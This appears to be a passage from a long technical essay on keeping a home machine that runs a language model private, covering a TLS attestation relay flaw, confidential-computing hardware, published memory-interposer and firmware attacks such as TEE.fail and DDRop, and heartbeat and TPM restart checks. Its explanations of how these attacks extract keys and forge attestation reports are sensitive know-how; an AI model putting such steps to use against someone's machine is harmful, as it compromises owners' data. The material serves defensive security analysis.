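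The tool was ProVerif, which searches for attacks on a protocol by someone who can read, block and alter every message but can't break the encryption. It found all seven choices insecure. If the field contains only the nonce from TLS, the attacker can open a connection to the genuine server with the same nonce, collect the report and present it to the client.

Including the server's public key in the report makes the attack harder, because the attacker then needs the matching private key. Cocos AI, a system for computing on data from several parties, creates a new key pair for each connection and puts a hash of the public key and the nonce in the report. *TLS and TEEs*, a reply from its developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, describes how the attack would work on Cocos AI. The attacker passes the client's opening message to the genuine server, which creates its keys and returns a valid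 report. If the attacker can get the new private key out of the server's protected memory, they can use it to complete their own handshake with the client. The client checks the nonce, the public key, the signature and the software, and all of them are correct.

### The vulnerability and the replies to it

The researchers told a vendor in October 2025, and the flaw in Cocos AI became CVE-2026-33697 in March 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected on both AMD and Intel hardware, and says a redesign in version 0.7.0 did not remove the problem. The attacker must first extract the temporary private key, for instance through physical access to the server. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) scores the flaw 7.5 out of 10, or high, even though the score accounts for the attack's difficulty and its need for local access.

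By 10 September 2026, Sardar and colleagues had counted 14 published vulnerability entries for attestation during the handshake, with severity scores from 6.3 to at least 9.0. That count overstates the number of separate flaws. Three entries describe the same flaw in Cocos AI, and one of the most severe, in Contrast, concerns rules that failed to detect some substituted software. The central finding is better supported, since it has passed peer review for ESORICS 2026, a computer security conference, and the ProVerif files are public, so others can rerun the analysis. According to Sardar, the company Trail of Bits missed the problem in its security review of Meta's system, which did not use formal methods.

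Miladinovic and colleagues accepted the result. They replied that their protocol is secure as long as the private key stays inside the TEE, but agreed that it shouldn't depend on that one assumption. They planned to change the handshake to meet level 2, and later to look into sending the report after the handshake. Van Lare (2026) argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the flaw is in one way of combining attestation with a connection, and that the hardware behind it is unaffected. His employer, Anjuna, sells an alternative, but the formal analysis supports him on this point because the attacks work even when every report is genuine.

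A private key is easier to steal from an ordinary home computer than from a cloud machine with a TEE, because a rootkit or a memory-reading card can copy it. But an attacker who can read the key while the owner is connected can usually read the conversation too, and so gains little from a relay. The relay matters most when the key lasts for months, because a key stolen at 11:10 then exposes the 13:00 message. If the machine creates a new key for each connection and discards it afterwards, the stolen key is useless by 13:00.

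New keys must also be unpredictable. Sardar and colleagues mention a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which are found in recent home desktops, that could make one of the processor's random-number instructions return insufficiently random values while reporting success. They don't claim that this has broken any attested connection, but it shows how an attacker might guess a key without reading the machine's memory.

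### Attestation after the handshake

Sardar and several colleagues want to move the report to after the handshake. By then both ends share the connection's final secrets, and TLS can derive another value from them, called an exporter. The home machine includes this value in its report, and the phone compares it with its own. An attacker in the middle has a separate connection to each device, and the two connections have different values. If the value is 41 between the phone and the attacker, and 87 between the attacker and the home machine, the report will contain 87 and the phone will reject it.

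Miladinovic and colleagues note the disadvantage that the connection can carry data before the check has finished. Here, the phone can simply hold the private message until the report has passed. It can also request another report later on the same connection, which suits an owner who wants one before each message.

The evidence that attestation after the handshake is safer is still incomplete. In April 2026 Sardar listed "no known attacks" against it, but July slides by Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, omit that line but report no attack. Sardar also has an interest in the outcome, because he helped present one of the proposals for attesting this way. IETF (2026) slides show that he and a colleague were still refining the proposal's formal analysis in March, when they asked an IETF working group to consider adopting the proposal.

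The standards question remained open in early October 2026. One draft for attestation during the handshake was withdrawn by its authors in July, but Sheffer was still revising another, *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (2026), in August. Products are changing faster. On 4 September, Privasys moved two of its software libraries to attestation after the handshake. On 10 September, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable. The Contrast entry of 27 September lists only versions before 1.16.0 as affected, which suggests that its developers have since fixed its acceptance of reports from any machine, but doesn't establish that they have also tied each report to its connection.

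### What the home machine would need

An exporter value or public key can tie a report to a connection only if the software requesting the report supplies the right one. A TPM signs whatever extra data it is given, without checking what the data means. Sardar and colleagues make the same point about AMD's TEE, whose firmware does not interpret the equivalent field. If a rootkit on the home machine, or an interposer on the wires to its TPM, can request a quote containing 41, the relay still succeeds. Tying the report to the connection therefore protects against an intruder who uses the original machine without controlling its software or its TPM.

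A stronger arrangement keeps the machine's long-term connection key inside the TPM, which can create a private key that never leaves the chip and works only while its registers hold specified values. The machine signs each handshake with this key, and the phone accepts no other. An intruder can't copy the key to another computer, and a machine that starts with altered software can't use it, provided the altered software is measured honestly. Mihalcea and colleagues describe a similar arrangement but also ask for a new report on each connection, because a check made when the owner first records the key can't show the machine's state months later. They also recommend that attestation supplement ordinary authentication rather than replace it.

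A rootkit installed after start-up could still use the TPM to sign a handshake for another computer, but it would have to stay on the machine to do so. The intruder could no longer read everything from elsewhere just by copying a key and leaving the software untouched.

Signal and Keylime don't provide this arrangement, even when used together. An owner who wants it would have to message the model over a direct connection, such as TLS, and adapt software to include that connection's details in the quote. Few people will want to build this, and a mistake could introduce a worse weakness than the one they meant to fix. A simpler precaution is to keep the disk encrypted and the screen locked, which makes the Signal keys harder to copy.

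### Measuring the distance to the chip

Forwarding a challenge takes time, so another approach is to time the answer, as Russell Fink and colleagues proposed in *Catching the Cuckoo* (2011). In their version of the attack, somebody takes the genuine computer away and leaves an impostor that forwards challenges to it over a fast link. The user's smart card requests quotes and times them with the TPM's own clock. Answers that take too long may indicate a relay.

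This is meant for a user who is at the computer. From another city, internet delays vary too much, which is also the problem with timing the graphics card. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a relay to a computer 100 kilometres away adds about one millisecond to the round trip, plus a little for the equipment. A relay to a van outside the house adds almost no delay.

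Suppose an honest answer takes 300 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, and a relay adds 1 millisecond. An alarm set to go off for only 1 per cent of honest answers would catch about 1.3 per cent of relayed ones. Averaging could bring both error rates down to 1 per cent, but the phone would need about 2,200 quotes, which would take 11 minutes. The average delay would also have to stay constant during that time, which a mobile connection can't guarantee.

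Distance-bounding protocols, which Stefan Brands and David Chaum introduced in 1993, are more precise. They time rapid exchanges of single bits to put an upper limit on the distance between two devices. This requires hardware that answers almost instantly, and a TPM takes far too long to sign. Even a perfect measurement from a phone 500 kilometres from home would show only that the machine is within 500 kilometres of the phone, a range that includes the owner's house and others nearby.

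Measuring the distance between the phone and the TPM doesn't expose an intruder who is using the original machine as an oracle, because the TPM may be exactly where the owner left it. The owner needs to know whether the program that decrypts the messages is running on the same computer as the TPM, and timing could help with this only if the verifier were in the same room.

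## Encrypted memory against an intruder with the machine in hand

On an ordinary computer, a rootkit in the kernel can read the whole conversation, so the owner has to detect it before sending another message. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to keep even the kernel out through encryption and isolation. If this works, the owner can safely send messages to a machine with a rootkit.

### What the processor keeps from other software

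Cloud companies are the main users of TEEs. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that with a TEE, one company runs the chip, the manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data. The customer can then use a cloud provider's computer without letting the provider see the data. At home, the owner both runs the chip and controls the data until an intruder takes over the machine's software. The intruder is then in the position of a dishonest cloud provider, which TEEs are meant to resist.

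Current TEEs usually protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A program called the hypervisor creates and manages virtual machines on a real computer, called the host, and can normally read everything inside them. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX prevent this.

The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), from the security news site, not the discussion forum, describes how AMD's version works. A table records who owns each page of memory, usually a four-kilobyte block, and what they may do with it. A small security processor on the chip sets up this table when the computer starts. The hardware then blocks a rootkit on the host from changing the protected virtual machine's memory, and a rootkit that tries to read that memory gets encrypted data at best.

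The security processor also measures the virtual machine's software at startup and signs the attestation reports. These reports don't need to cover the host's operating system, its drivers or the motherboard's firmware, because none of these should be able to read the conversation, so the owner can update the host without causing a check to fail. An intruder who rewrites the motherboard's firmware can't simply send false measurements, because that firmware no longer does the measuring.

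As with a TPM, the measurement covers only the virtual machine's startup, so later reports won't reveal a rootkit that someone adds after logging in to it as an administrator. The owner should therefore build the virtual machine with no way to log in from the physical machine's keyboard, and keep the host's password separate.

The way a program uses memory also leaks some information. In its May 2026 bulletin *TDXRay*, AMD advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secret data, because a host may be able to observe the pattern. A language model's server looks up each piece of the user's text in a table before processing it, so its accesses depend on the text. AMD said the research behind the bulletin revealed no new flaw in its products, but the company leaves this problem to the server's developers.

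### Confer's design

Confer, the chat service that prompted the discussion on Hacker News, runs its models inside a TEE. A conversation starts like this:

1. The user's device opens an encrypted connection to the software inside the TEE.
2. The TEE returns an attestation report, which includes the measurement of its software and is tied to the key for that connection.
3. The device checks the chip maker's signature, the key and the measurement, which has to match a version that Confer has published.
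4. The device sends the message, which only the software inside the TEE can decrypt.

The measurement covers the kernel, the initrd and the kernel's start-up options. One of those options is a hash for dm-verity, the Linux feature that can also protect against a malicious disk. That hash depends on every file on the system's disk image, so a short report can cover thousands of files, including Python scripts, which the standard Linux file measurements can miss.

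Confer publishes its source code, so outsiders can build the software and compare the result with the measurement. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how similar services also keep public logs of attestation reports and code changes, which let an auditor check later what ran on a particular day. The owner of a home machine has less need of public logs because they can build the disk image on a trusted computer and save its measurement on their phone.

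To copy this design, the owner would have to run Signal inside the protected virtual machine with the model. If Signal ran on the host, a rootkit could read each message as Signal decrypted it, even though the model's memory was encrypted.

### Extending the protection to the graphics card

The processor's TEE doesn't automatically cover a separate graphics card, where most language models run. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre card, was the first with a protected mode of its own, according to Hazy Research. In this mode, the card's hardware stops the rest of the computer from accessing the part of the card's memory that holds the model and the conversation.

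The H100 can't protect the conversation on its own. As Hazy Research points out, a program on the main processor handles the readable text, divides it into tokens and starts the H100's calculations. Both the H100 and that program therefore need protection.

The driver inside the protected virtual machine connects to the card by checking its attestation report and agreeing on encryption keys with it. Data then crosses the host's memory and the card's connector encrypted, so a rootkit on the host can delay or block the data but can't read it. The owner's phone needs two reports, one from the processor showing which software is in the virtual machine and one from the card showing that the card is genuine and in its protected mode.

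*OpenPcc* (2026) combined these checks in a working system with Intel TDX, an H100 and Llama-3 8B, a small language model. Its own checks and encryption added less than 10 per cent to the time the card spent computing a response. That excludes the time added by the underlying hardware protection, which the researchers measured separately. Even so, speed is unlikely to stop an owner from doing this.

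Intel (2026) promotes a newer feature called TDX Connect as end-to-end protection for AI workloads. If the processor and the card both support it, the card can exchange data directly with protected memory instead of going through a shared area of the host's memory.

### What a home buyer can get

AMD's May bulletin covers only EPYC server and embedded chips. It doesn't list the Ryzen processors in most home desktops or the EPYC 4004 and 4005 series, which are inexpensive server chips that fit desktop motherboards. An owner therefore can't tell from the EPYC name alone whether the bulletin covers a chip.

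Intel's protection is also for servers. Intel's October 2025 announcement, *TEE.fail*, lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 in connection with an attack on these technologies. Intel also plans to drop SGX from servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. SGX is an older TEE already missing from Intel's recent home processors.

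| Part | Models with the protection | Main obstacle at home |
|---|---|---|
| AMD processor | EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series | Needs a server motherboard |
| Intel processor | Recent Xeon server chips | Needs a server motherboard and at least eight memory modules |
| NVIDIA graphics card | H100 and some later data-centre and server cards | Can cost tens of thousands of dollars; GeForce gaming cards don't have it |

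A determined home buyer can get all of this, since shops sell server parts to anyone and the cheaper EPYC and Xeon chips cost less than a top gaming card. The main difficulty is the graphics card, because no gaming card has a protected mode, including the NVIDIA 5090 in Buterin's laptop. Apple's computers have a Secure Enclave that protects keys, but an owner can't run a language model in it.

An owner could avoid buying an H100 by running the model on the server processor alone, inside its encrypted memory. This is slower because the computer has to read the model's active weights for every token it writes. For example, a processor that reads 400 gigabytes a second could produce at most 20 tokens a second from a model with 20 gigabytes of active weights, compared with the 90 that Buterin gets. Many people would find 20 tokens a second fast enough for conversation, but tedious for an agent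 that reads a lot of email.

Some business computers are sold with memory encryption that doesn't isolate programs from one another. The processor encrypts everything with one key and decrypts it for any software that has permission to read it. This helps if a thief pulls out a memory module, but a kernel rootkit can still read everything in plain text.

### An intruder who brings only a rootkit

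Suppose the owner has the right hardware and has installed all its updates. At 11:10 the intruder adds a rootkit to the host's kernel, and at 13:00 the owner requests a report and sends a private message. The report passes despite the rootkit, but this time the pass isn't misleading, because the report doesn't cover the host and the rootkit can't read the message. The owner never learns that anyone entered the house, but the conversation stays private.

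That protection depends on the chip working as designed, and in 2026 researchers published several software attacks that defeat AMD's version. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes one from January. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes another from April, and The Hacker News reported two more in November.

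| Attack | What it needs besides control of the host's software | Result | AMD's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | A processor core shared with the protected virtual machine | Runs the attacker's code inside the virtual machine | Microcode in July and October 2025 |
| Fabricked | Altered motherboard firmware | Reads and changes protected memory; forges reports | Firmware updates |
| Mior | Altered motherboard firmware and an expansion card, such as a graphics card | Reads and changes protected memory; forges reports | Security firmware dated 12 August 2026; motherboard firmware planned for December |
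| Skyfall | Nothing further | Reads data left in the processor, including a disk key in a test | Microcode dated 12 August 2026; motherboard firmware planned for November |

(Microcode is low-level code that controls how a processor carries out its instructions.)

Fabricked and Mior both interfere with the table that records who owns each page of memory. In Fabricked, altered motherboard firmware leaves the chip's memory routing unlocked, and the attacker uses this to discard the security processor's writes when it tries to fill in the table. The security processor then reports a successful start. Mior instead sends those writes to a card that can return the expected values if the security processor checks them. *Mior* (2026) calls this a software-only attack, but the tests depended on altered motherboard firmware. The attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts on one recent EPYC chip.

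Both attacks are more practical in a house than the phrase "malicious cloud host" suggests. A prepared intruder could rewrite the motherboard's firmware chip in a single visit, and a machine built to run language models may already contain a suitable card. But the machine sets up the table only at start-up, so the intruder would have to restart it. Skyfall needs neither a card nor altered firmware. *SKYFALL* describes it as an attack by privileged software, and a kernel rootkit that controls the hypervisor has that level of access.

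Details of Mior became public in November, but AMD planned to send its fixed motherboard firmware to server makers only in December, and each maker then has to prepare an update for its own boards. An SEV-SNP report includes the versions of the chip's security firmware and microcode, so the owner's verifier should reject any version older than the fixes. That check also catches an intruder who reinstalls old, vulnerable versions, but it doesn't help until a fix is available.

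For an owner worried about a former partner with a USB stick, a correctly configured TEE is probably the best protection available, because it works even if the rootkit goes undetected. A state agency might know of an unpublished flaw, which is quite plausible given four public attacks in one year. The agency would still have a much harder job than on an ordinary computer, where any kernel rootkit can read the model's memory.

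### Two gaps in memory encryption

An intruder who opens the case can also attack the encrypted memory from outside the processor, with an interposer next to a memory module. The interposer doesn't have to break the encryption, because the standard method used in these servers, AES-XTS, always encrypts a value at a given address in the same way:

*C* = *E*(*P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*

Here *P* is a 16-byte block of data, *C* is the encrypted block that goes to the memory module, and *E* is encryption with a secret key. The symbol ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit. *T* is a secret number that depends on the block's address. The formula does not depend on when the processor writes the data.

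In a toy version of deterministic encryption, the word "yes" at address 500 always becomes 71, and "no" always becomes 26. An attacker whose interposer records 71, 71 and 26 can tell that the value stayed the same and then changed. If the attacker learns by other means that 71 stands for "yes", they can recognise "yes" at that address every time.

The same property lets an attacker use old data. Suppose the processor sends 26 to the memory module to replace "yes" with "no", but the interposer blocks the write. The processor later reads 71, decrypts it to "yes" and acts on the old answer. Preventing this requires freshness, a guarantee that memory returns the latest value written to it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares memory without freshness to a locked notebook whose pages have no numbers or dates.

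Intel's original SGX for home computers had better protection against both problems. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that Intel gave this up when it moved SGX to servers, to increase encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Most useful language models wouldn't fit in 512 megabytes, so an owner can't solve these problems by buying an old computer with the stronger design.

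### From altered memory modules to cheap interposers

BadRAM, an attack published in December 2024, needed no interposer. Each memory module has a small chip that stores the module's size, and the researchers used about $10 of equipment to make that chip overstate it. MiTAC Computing says this could let an attacker overwrite memory. The computer uses addresses for memory that doesn't exist, so two addresses lead to the same memory cell. Malicious host software can then use an unprotected address to change protected data.

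AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists third- and fourth-generation EPYC chips as affected by BadRAM. AMD released firmware to address it and recommended memory modules that lock the information about their size. An owner can install the firmware and use such modules, which makes BadRAM less worrying than the attacks that followed it.

Battering RAM, an attack from 2025, uses an interposer for DDR4, an older type of memory. The interposer behaves normally while the computer starts, which gets it past a check for duplicate addresses, and then creates duplicates by redirecting some addresses. Keysight (2025) puts the interposer's cost at under $50. The attack let the researchers read and change memory protected by SGX, and falsify attestation for AMD's virtual machines. KU Leuven (2025), one of the universities involved, said that somebody with physical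 access to the motherboard could carry it out without leaving a trace.

WireTap, published around the same time, reads memory traffic without altering it. It used a set-up that cost about $1,000 to record encrypted DDR4 traffic, then used repeated values to recover an SGX attestation key. With that key, an attacker could sign reports that a verifier couldn't distinguish from genuine ones.

### TEE.fail

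In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues extended WireTap's approach to DDR5, the memory in current servers, with an attack called TEE.fail. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues used less than $1,000 worth of second-hand parts, including an outdated logic analyser, which records electrical signals, and assembled the interposer with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

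The attack needed control of the host as well as the interposer. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for TDX, but the equipment could monitor only one of a server's memory channels, so the researchers changed the operating system's kernel to send the data they wanted through that channel. They also used this control to force data out of the processor's internal storage and to time the recording precisely.

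Chuang and colleagues targeted the key that an Intel processor uses to certify attestation reports. The signing program combines that key with a secret number *k*, which it uses for only one signature. The program processes *k* a few bits at a time, using those bits to choose an entry from a table. Chuang and colleagues made a dictionary of the encrypted entries and matched each lookup against it. If each lookup used four bits, for example, there would be 16 possible entries, and 64 lookups would reveal all 256 bits of *k*.

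One signature is then enough to calculate the private key:

private key = (*s* × *k* − *h*) ÷ *r*

The numbers *r* and *s* are the signature, and *h* is the hash of what the program signed. (The calculation uses modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round after reaching a fixed limit.) The attacker can already get everything except *k*.

The Intel machine was fully updated and had the most trusted attestation status. With its key, the researchers could sign a report describing any software they chose, without running that software in a TEE. They also recovered signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server chips. AMD's option to hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor didn't prevent this, because the interposer read the signals outside the processor.

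The attack also defeated checks on graphics cards. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and a program for using a language model then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection. Only the software in the processor's TEE could confirm that the attested card was the one in use, and the researchers could now forge that software's report.

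This evidence shows that binary132 was right in the Hacker News argument about physical access. It had been public for over two months when the two commenters argued.

Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting reports only from a list of approved processors, much as the owner's phone can accept reports from only one recorded chip. But an intruder in the house has access to the approved processor and can try to extract its key. If they succeed, they can remove the interposer and leave with the key, and the owner may find no sign of the extraction on the phone or in a later inspection of the case.

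### DDRop

TEE.fail's interposer could only observe memory traffic, and it had to slow the memory down, which made it easier to notice. DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, runs at full speed and changes what the processor reads. De Meulemeester and colleagues put the parts for one set at $159 when bought for a batch of ten, excluding labour and research. They say someone can install it in minutes, and they have published the designs.

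DDRop makes a memory module discard selected writes without notifying the processor, so the old encrypted data stays in place and still decrypts correctly. Once the interposer is installed, the attacker does everything else through software and doesn't need to stay in the house.

On Intel TDX, the researchers used this against page tables, which map a virtual machine's addresses to physical memory. Intel's trusted firmware clears each new table by writing empty entries to it. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that DDRop drops those writes, so the table keeps data that the attacker put there beforehand. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any location in memory.

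De Meulemeester and colleagues switched another virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the host read its memory. Each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of working, so at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 97 per cent of the time. After copying the memory, they restored the original settings, and the virtual machine's attestation status didn't change.

They also started a malicious virtual machine and replaced its launch measurement with that of a trusted one. Intel's firmware then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. An owner who had recorded the processor's identity would not detect the attack by checking it, because the report comes from the right processor. The owner's phone could accept the report and send the next private message to the intruder's virtual machine.

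TDX has an optional mode called cryptographic integrity, which checks encrypted memory more carefully for tampering. An owner should turn it on because it prevents the debug attack on somebody else's virtual machine, although it doesn't stop an attacker from forging the measurement.

DDRop has a more limited effect on AMD's technology, according to SC Media, although it can still interfere with AMD's protected virtual machines. That isn't a strong reason to prefer AMD for a home machine, because TEE.fail had already recovered keys from a protected AMD virtual machine, and AMD also had to deal with four software attacks in 2026.

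### Who is responsible for physical security

Intel and AMD say that these attacks are outside their threat models, the lists of attackers that a product is supposed to resist. *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD's response to TEE.fail, says that the company plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP doesn't cover physical attacks. Intel said after WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel declined to issue a vulnerability number and kept the same position after TEE.fail.

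AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needs physical access. AMD released fixes for it in December 2025, though it still calls the attack outside its threat model. An update can't fix TEE.fail. Intel indicated to Chuang and colleagues that it couldn't change the memory encryption in existing processors with new microcode.

The researchers don't dispute what the manufacturers promised. Chuang and colleagues object that many services use TEEs because they don't trust whoever has the machine, and that anyone can join some of those services with a computer in any location. The low cost of the equipment also undermines the claim that such attacks require a well-funded laboratory. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose technicians can reach the servers. They also list tampering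 during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement, which is close to derefr's case.

The researchers have the better argument about how companies advertise TEEs, but the manufacturers' statements are more useful to someone deciding what to buy. Intel advises users to understand how well the machines they rely on are physically protected. Some services have begun to verify that a processor is in a secure cloud facility, Chuang and colleagues report, but a computer in an empty house could not pass that check.

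TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes a new family of AMD chips that resist tampering, using a layer of sensors that can stop the chip from starting after an attack. The chips are specialised for uses such as defence systems and industrial equipment, and samples are due in the second half of 2027. AMD says they aren't tamper-proof. They also wouldn't protect an ordinary server processor's connection to its memory.

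De Meulemeester and colleagues say that people needn't worry about DDRop on everyday laptops and phones. That is because those devices don't use the technologies DDRop attacks, not because they are better protected. On an ordinary home AI machine, an intruder with a kernel rootkit can read the conversation directly, so they have no reason to build an interposer.

### An intruder who also brings an interposer

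A passing report from a TEE is weak evidence that this intruder hasn't compromised the machine. The intruder may use TEE.fail to obtain the key that makes reports trustworthy. On an Intel machine, the intruder can use DDRop to get the genuine processor to sign a false measurement. In either case, the phone may accept a report at 13:00 from software that sends the owner's message to the intruder. Checking more often wouldn't help, because the intruder can produce a passing report each time.

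Besides the circuit board, both attacks require control of the host's software, and DDRop also assumes control of the motherboard's firmware. The researchers demonstrated the attacks on particular servers, so an intruder would have to learn which processor and memory the owner has and practise on similar equipment. That is too much trouble for most burglars or jealous partners, but it is well within the means of a police unit with a month and a court order. Nobody has publicly reported such an attack in a home.

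The intruder also has to switch the machine off to fit an interposer between a memory module and its slot. The DDRop interposer then stays inside the case, where the owner could find it after returning home. Before then, the sign most likely to reach the owner is the machine's downtime.

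## Restarts, lost contact and the release of disk keys

An intruder who rewrites the firmware chip or fits an interposer has to switch the home machine off first. If the machine sends regular heartbeats, the owner can learn of the interruption even on days when they don't message it. It's harder to decide what the interruption means. If the disk is encrypted, the restarted machine can't answer messages until the disk is unlocked, so someone or something also has to decide whether to unlock it.

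### Heartbeats in networks of small devices

Most research on detecting absence concerns networks of small devices, such as factory sensors, where an attacker might remove a device, tamper with it and put it back. In 2016, Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues proposed an early attestation protocol for this problem, *DARPA* (Device Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks), which is unrelated to the American defence research agency.

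In the DARPA attestation protocol, every device sends its neighbours a signed, timestamped heartbeat at fixed intervals. The neighbours check it, log it and pass it on. The operator later collects the logs and looks for gaps. An attacker who has taken a device apart may have its signing key, and could then produce valid heartbeats from that point on, but can no longer send the one the device missed in time.

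The interval between heartbeats has to be short enough that no attack fits inside it. Ibrahim and colleagues calculate the longest absence that could go unnoticed:

longest unnoticed absence = heartbeat interval + 2 × largest clock difference + transmission time

Suppose heartbeats are due every 60 seconds, the clocks differ by at most one second and a message takes up to two seconds to arrive. A device whose clock is fast might send its 11:00:00 heartbeat at 10:59:59, and its neighbours might accept the next one as late as 11:01:03. It could therefore be offline for 64 seconds without leaving a gap in the logs. DARPA detects any attack that keeps a device offline for longer than that.

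A home machine has no neighbours of this kind, so the verifier outside the house has to take their place. It should alert the owner as soon as a heartbeat is late, since a log that the owner reads after the trip can't protect any messages. The verifier should also rely on its own clock. Ibrahim and colleagues found that malware on a listening device could set back its clock so that the device accepted a late heartbeat, and concluded that each device needed a clock software couldn't change. *SAFEd* (Visintin, Conti and Toffalini, 2019) avoids synchronised clocks and treats a device as absent when it takes too long to reply, which is simpler for a home.

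The heartbeat also has to come from the machine itself. An intruder can plug a laptop into the router, give it the machine's network address and answer an ordinary ping. If the heartbeat uses a key stored on the disk, an intruder who copies that key from the running machine can send heartbeats from the laptop while the machine is taken apart. A fresh TPM quote is a much better heartbeat, because a TPM without power can't sign anything.

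### Group keys that expire

*Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer, 2017) describes a stricter protocol, now known as SCAPI, that cuts a device off from the network if it disappears for too long. One device, the leader, creates a new random group key for each period. A device has to show that it has the current key to receive the next one, so a device that misses a key can't request any later ones. The other devices then stop communicating with it, and its report never reaches the operator.

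A device stores at most two keys, one for the current period and one for the next. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer therefore require each period to last no more than half the time an attack takes. If an attack takes ten minutes, each period can last up to five minutes. An intruder who switches a device off at 11:01 can't extract its keys for 11:00–11:05 and 11:05–11:10 until 11:11, after both have expired. If the attack took only seven minutes, the intruder would have the second key at 11:08 and could use it to request the next one.

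Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer designed SCAPI partly to fix weaknesses in DARPA. The number of messages DARPA sends grows with the square of the number of devices, and one lost heartbeat can make the whole network look compromised. SCAPI sends far fewer messages, and it can identify the affected devices as long as fewer than half are compromised. If the leader fails, the other devices elect a new one. These improvements matter little to the owner of one machine, who might still want the lockout. The owner's phone could refuse to send private messages to a machine that had missed a key until the owner had inspected it.

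The drawback is that a five-minute broadband fault would have the same effect as an intruder. That would be out of proportion to a router restart, especially on the first day of a two-week trip. Most owners would be better off with a warning that they can judge for themselves.

Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 40 protocols in *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* and found that some count a silent device as unhealthy while others report it separately as unresponsive. A home verifier should report it separately, because a failed measurement and a dead router need different responses. One protocol in the review, HolA, starts sending heartbeats only after a device misses an attestation, and continues until the device answers or has been out of contact long enough for an attack. A home verifier could do something similar by checking every few seconds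 after a missed report. The checks would show whether the machine had been unreachable for ten seconds or ten minutes.

### The minimum time offline

Ahmadi and colleagues sort the methods for detecting a physical attack into heartbeats, regularly changed secrets, and attestation so frequent that no attack fits between two reports. All three depend on the assumption that a physical attack takes the device offline for some minimum time.

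DARPA's estimate of that time comes from attacks on chips, where removing the packaging and probing the circuits can take from several hours to weeks in a laboratory. An intruder in a house seldom needs to do this. Rewriting the firmware chip might take the machine offline for 10 to 30 minutes, and altering an unencrypted boot loader from a USB stick takes only a minute or two plus the restarts. A heartbeat every minute would easily catch the firmware attack and should catch the boot loader attack, while an hourly report could miss both.

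Some intrusions never take the machine offline, so no heartbeat interval is short enough to detect them. Examples include a rootkit loaded on an unlocked machine, a memory attack that copies an approved Thunderbolt device, and a camera above the desk. DARPA excludes attacks that extract secrets without switching the device off. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that somebody would probably notice the bulky equipment such attacks need, but that argument does not apply to an empty house.

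A very short interruption may also fit between two heartbeats. An intruder who knows that heartbeats arrive on the minute could unplug the network cable at one second past, fit a tap in 20 seconds and reconnect the cable unnoticed. If the verifier sent one challenge at an unpredictable moment in each minute, it would have roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting the interruption. Challenges every ten seconds would detect it every time, but would also detect many more harmless faults.

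### Counting restarts

A network fault and a restart can look identical from outside, since both stop the heartbeats for a few minutes. The TPM can help the owner tell them apart. Besides the register values, every quote includes some information about the TPM's own history:

- The reset count goes up each time the TPM starts afresh, as it does when the computer restarts.
- The restart count, despite its name, usually goes up when the computer wakes from sleep.
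- The clock records how long the TPM has been running, in milliseconds, and keeps its value when the power is off.
- A "safe" flag indicates whether the clock may have gone backwards.

In the TPM code that Android publishes, the TPM updates both counts as it starts. If it lost power without an orderly shutdown, it also marks its clock as unsafe, because the last saved value may be out of date.

Suppose the reset count is 41 when the owner leaves at 8:00. An intruder switches the machine off at 11:02, works on it for ten minutes, and restarts it with the original software. At 13:00 every register has its expected value, so a verifier that checks only the registers will pass the machine. But the reset count is now 42, and the TPM signed it together with the registers. A rootkit can't change the signed count back to 41 without invalidating the signature.

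The TPM can also help establish when the restart happened. The TPM2_GetTime command returns a signed statement that includes the time since the TPM last powered on, and wolfSSL, which publishes software for TPMs, has an example program that uses it to report uptime. At 13:00 the reported uptime would be 1 hour 48 minutes, so the machine started at 11:12. If the intruder shut it down properly, the TPM's clock would have advanced by only 4 hours 50 minutes since 8:00, leaving ten minutes unaccounted for. That calculation is less reliable if the intruder pulled out the plug, and it fails on boards that keep the TPM powered while the computer is off. Anyone with the TPM's owner password, which many people leave blank, can move the clock forward to hide the missing time, but they can't lower the reset count that way.

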